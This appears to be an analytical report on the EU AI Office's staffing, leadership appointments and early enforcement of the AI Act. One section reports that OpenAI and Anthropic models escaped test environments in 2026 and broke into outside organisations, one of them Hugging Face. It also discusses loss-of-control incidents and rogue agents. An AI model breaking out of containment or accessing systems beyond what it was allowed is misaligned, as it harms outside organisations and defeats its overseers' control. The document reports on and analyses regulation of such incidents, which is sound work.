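No public source found so far names a permanent or acting successor to Gross as head of Unit A2, or a new deputy director of the AI Office. The Commission may have filled both posts without attracting much notice.

On 19 December 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that a recent departure made more leadership changes likely at the Office. Bertuzzi probably meant Gross's departure, since MLex had reported Gross's promotion three weeks earlier. The staff directory EUmatrix still listed Gross in Unit A2 in April 2026, but that entry was almost certainly out of date, because EBRAINS had already described the job as his previous one.

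Two public records would probably settle the question. One is DG CNECT's organisation chart of 1 June 2026, listed on the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* page. The other is the record of meetings with lobbyists. Commission managers must publish information on these meetings and their minutes, so any head of Unit A2 who met a model developer's lobbyists in 2026 should appear there.

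No name has emerged for Gross's successor, so there is nothing reliable to report about their background or views. If the unit had no head for part of 2026, Sioli or a senior colleague presumably filled in. Who led the unit matters because cases against model developers first became possible in the summer after Gross left.

### The AI Safety unit and the scientific adviser

A long vacancy would not be unusual for the AI Office. The AI Safety unit had no head for its first eighteen months.

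Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) reported in June 2024, citing the news outlet Contexte, that the politician Dragoș Tudorache would lead the unit. Tudorache had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament with Benifei and pressed hard for a European AI agency or office during the negotiations. Four days later, Agence Europe named the heads of several other units, including Cécile Huet for AI and robotics and Martin Bailey for the "societal benefits" of AI, and reported that two positions were still open. Tudorache did not become the unit's head, either because Contexte was wrong or because the plan fell through. His appointment would have put another of the Act's makers, alongside Gross and Sioli, in charge of applying it.

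Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* blamed the Office's hiring problems on low pay, slow procedures and pressure to have enough member states represented among the staff. It counted well over 100 responsibilities for the Office, which was then still looking for a head of AI safety. These explanations are plausible for the staff as a whole but less convincing for a single management post that stayed open for a year and a half. The Commission may not have found a candidate it could agree on.

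Matthieu Delescluse became head of Unit A2 in December 2025, so the unit had no head while the Office decided what it would expect of the largest developers. He had about seven months before the Office's enforcement powers took effect. Bertuzzi called the post "crucial" and said Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy.

The Office still had no lead scientific adviser when Delescluse was appointed, but it later chose Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford. According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, he supports the scientific assessment of general-purpose models and the Office's work on innovation, testing and model evaluation. The university linked the appointment to the start of enforcement. He arrived at about the time officials might need to use the Office's tests, whereas a year earlier he could have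 helped to design them.

### How many people enforce the Act

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in the AI Safety unit, according to the parliamentary reply from Virkkunen that Agence Europe reported around June 2026. Most of that unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the question after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model.

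Other figures differ slightly. In May 2026 the European Commission said the Office had more than 125 people. On 28 July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the *New York Times* found about 40 people in the AI Safety unit in late September. Some of these counts may predate the articles or leave out administrative staff. "About 40" is the safest figure for the AI Safety unit.

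None of these figures is for Unit A2 alone. By one count, the two units together have 71 people, which would leave Unit A2 with roughly 30 to 35. This inferred estimate could be off by several people because the figures may come from different months. If it is about right, the two units make up half of the AI Office.

Given the unit's other tasks, only some of these thirty or so people can be working on cases at any one time.

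The Commission plans to expand both units. In a joint call for recruits that closed on 8 September 2026, it estimated about 40 openings for contract staff over 2027, mainly in these two units. If nobody left, they would grow from 71 people to around 110. The recruits would include specialists in loss of control, the security of model weights and the economics of AI, some of whom would work on joint investigations with member states.

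The terms may make it hard for the Commission to compete with AI companies for these people. Candidates must be EU citizens and pass the EU's selection tests. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six. Since the Commission has at least five years from a breach to impose a fine, a long case could outlast the contracts of the people who started it. The posts also depend on the 2027 budget, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment.

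### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. The requests are sometimes misdated to September.

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm, Prighter, represents model providers in the EU, wrote that supervision had been "very cooperative" until August. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which he found misleading. He took them to mean that the Office expected providers to have used the grace period to prepare their documentation, check whether their models counted as posing systemic risk, and either sign the code of practice or find another way to comply. Providers of systemic-risk models, the Act's term for the most advanced ones, had to answer extra questions about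 their additional duties.

Virkkunen confirmed the requests that week in an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She said they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the companies. Euractiv described the copyright requests as an avalanche. On 9 October she said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Mätzler describes a wider group of recipients, most likely because many providers received questions about copyright and documentation, while only a few also received questions about safety.

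The safety questions dealt with security, evaluation by outsiders, and how developers monitor the use of their models. On security, the Office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. These questions were more about how a developer controls its models than about what the models produce. Shortly before enforcement began, however, Fortune (2026) had given sexually explicit material and fake photos and videos as examples of what Brussels would look for.

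The AI Office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower channel, and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. These could help a small staff learn about problems that a provider would not disclose voluntarily. They also produce more messages to sort, and the Commission's call for recruits includes people to do that.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside organisations during tests, which gave the AI Office its first likely cases. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent requests for information, according to a Euronews report of 14 October summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

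The date of these requests is uncertain. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates them to October and, drawing on a Bloomberg report, says they covered the breaches and whether organisations in the EU had been affected. That suggests these letters were separate from the general questions of 24 August. If so, the formal questions about the breaches came more than two months after the companies disclosed them.

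The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing. He said its drafters had not imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it would be a stretch to say a company had put an escaped agent into service.

An unnamed Commission official accepted part of this, telling Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has EU customers. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

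The comparison is a good reason to want such a rule, but it does not show that the Act contains one. The exemption depends on whether a company has put the model on the market, and a model can do damage in the EU without anyone offering it there.

The Commission's other argument looks stronger. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 of the Act supports this because it requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks from developing a model as well as from selling and using it. A company could still reply that the exemption covers development before release under the whole Act, including Article 55, but this reply would be weaker if any of the models involved was already on sale.

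Unit A2 handles legal questions of this kind, so its advice probably matters more here than in an ordinary case. A defeat in court would do damage well beyond these two companies, because it could put much of what happens inside AI laboratories outside the Office's authority. That is a fair reason to take some time over the decision.

Formal proceedings could begin in December 2026 or be delayed until January, according to the Bloomberg report. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". As of 6 December, it had not announced proceedings against either company. Opening proceedings would not mean the Commission had found that the companies broke the law.

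### The critics and the Commission's reply

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's party, complained on a Politico podcast in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted, according to Uuk. Voss also said that the Commission worked in ways unsuited to such a fast-moving technology and had neglected the question of who is liable when AI causes harm.

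The criticism that the AI Office has been slow is only partly fair. It had no enforcement powers when the OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, and it sent its first letters three weeks after gaining those powers. It has moved more slowly since then. If proceedings against OpenAI open in January, they will start about six months after the break-in.

According to a late-September *New York Times* article, which Uuk also summarises, a shortage of staff and money has hampered enforcement, and fears about competitiveness have slowed the Act's implementation. The article also reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to step up regulation, given the economic and geopolitical harm it might cause if other countries did not follow. Hiring more staff would not resolve their indecision, because Unit A2 cannot make the commissioners pursue a case.

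The Act's Scientific Panel is a group of independent experts who advise the Office. The European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how far people can still monitor what models do, and self-improving AI. According to Euronews, the experts warned that leading laboratories were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported. If they are right, the Office will miss some important cases because it relies heavily on what companies disclose. In November Uuk reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

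Virkkunen has responded mainly by defending the law. On the day of the panel's meeting, she called the existing rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). At another conference, she made much the same argument about trust as Sioli, promised to keep enforcing the rules, and called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. In Dublin on 14 October, she said the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply.

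This does not really answer critics who think the Office has too few people or is too cautious. Those problems remain even if the rules are adequate, as Virkkunen believes. The Commission's most concrete answer on staffing is its plan to recruit about 40 people. But they would arrive during 2027, so few if any would be in place for a decision on OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January.
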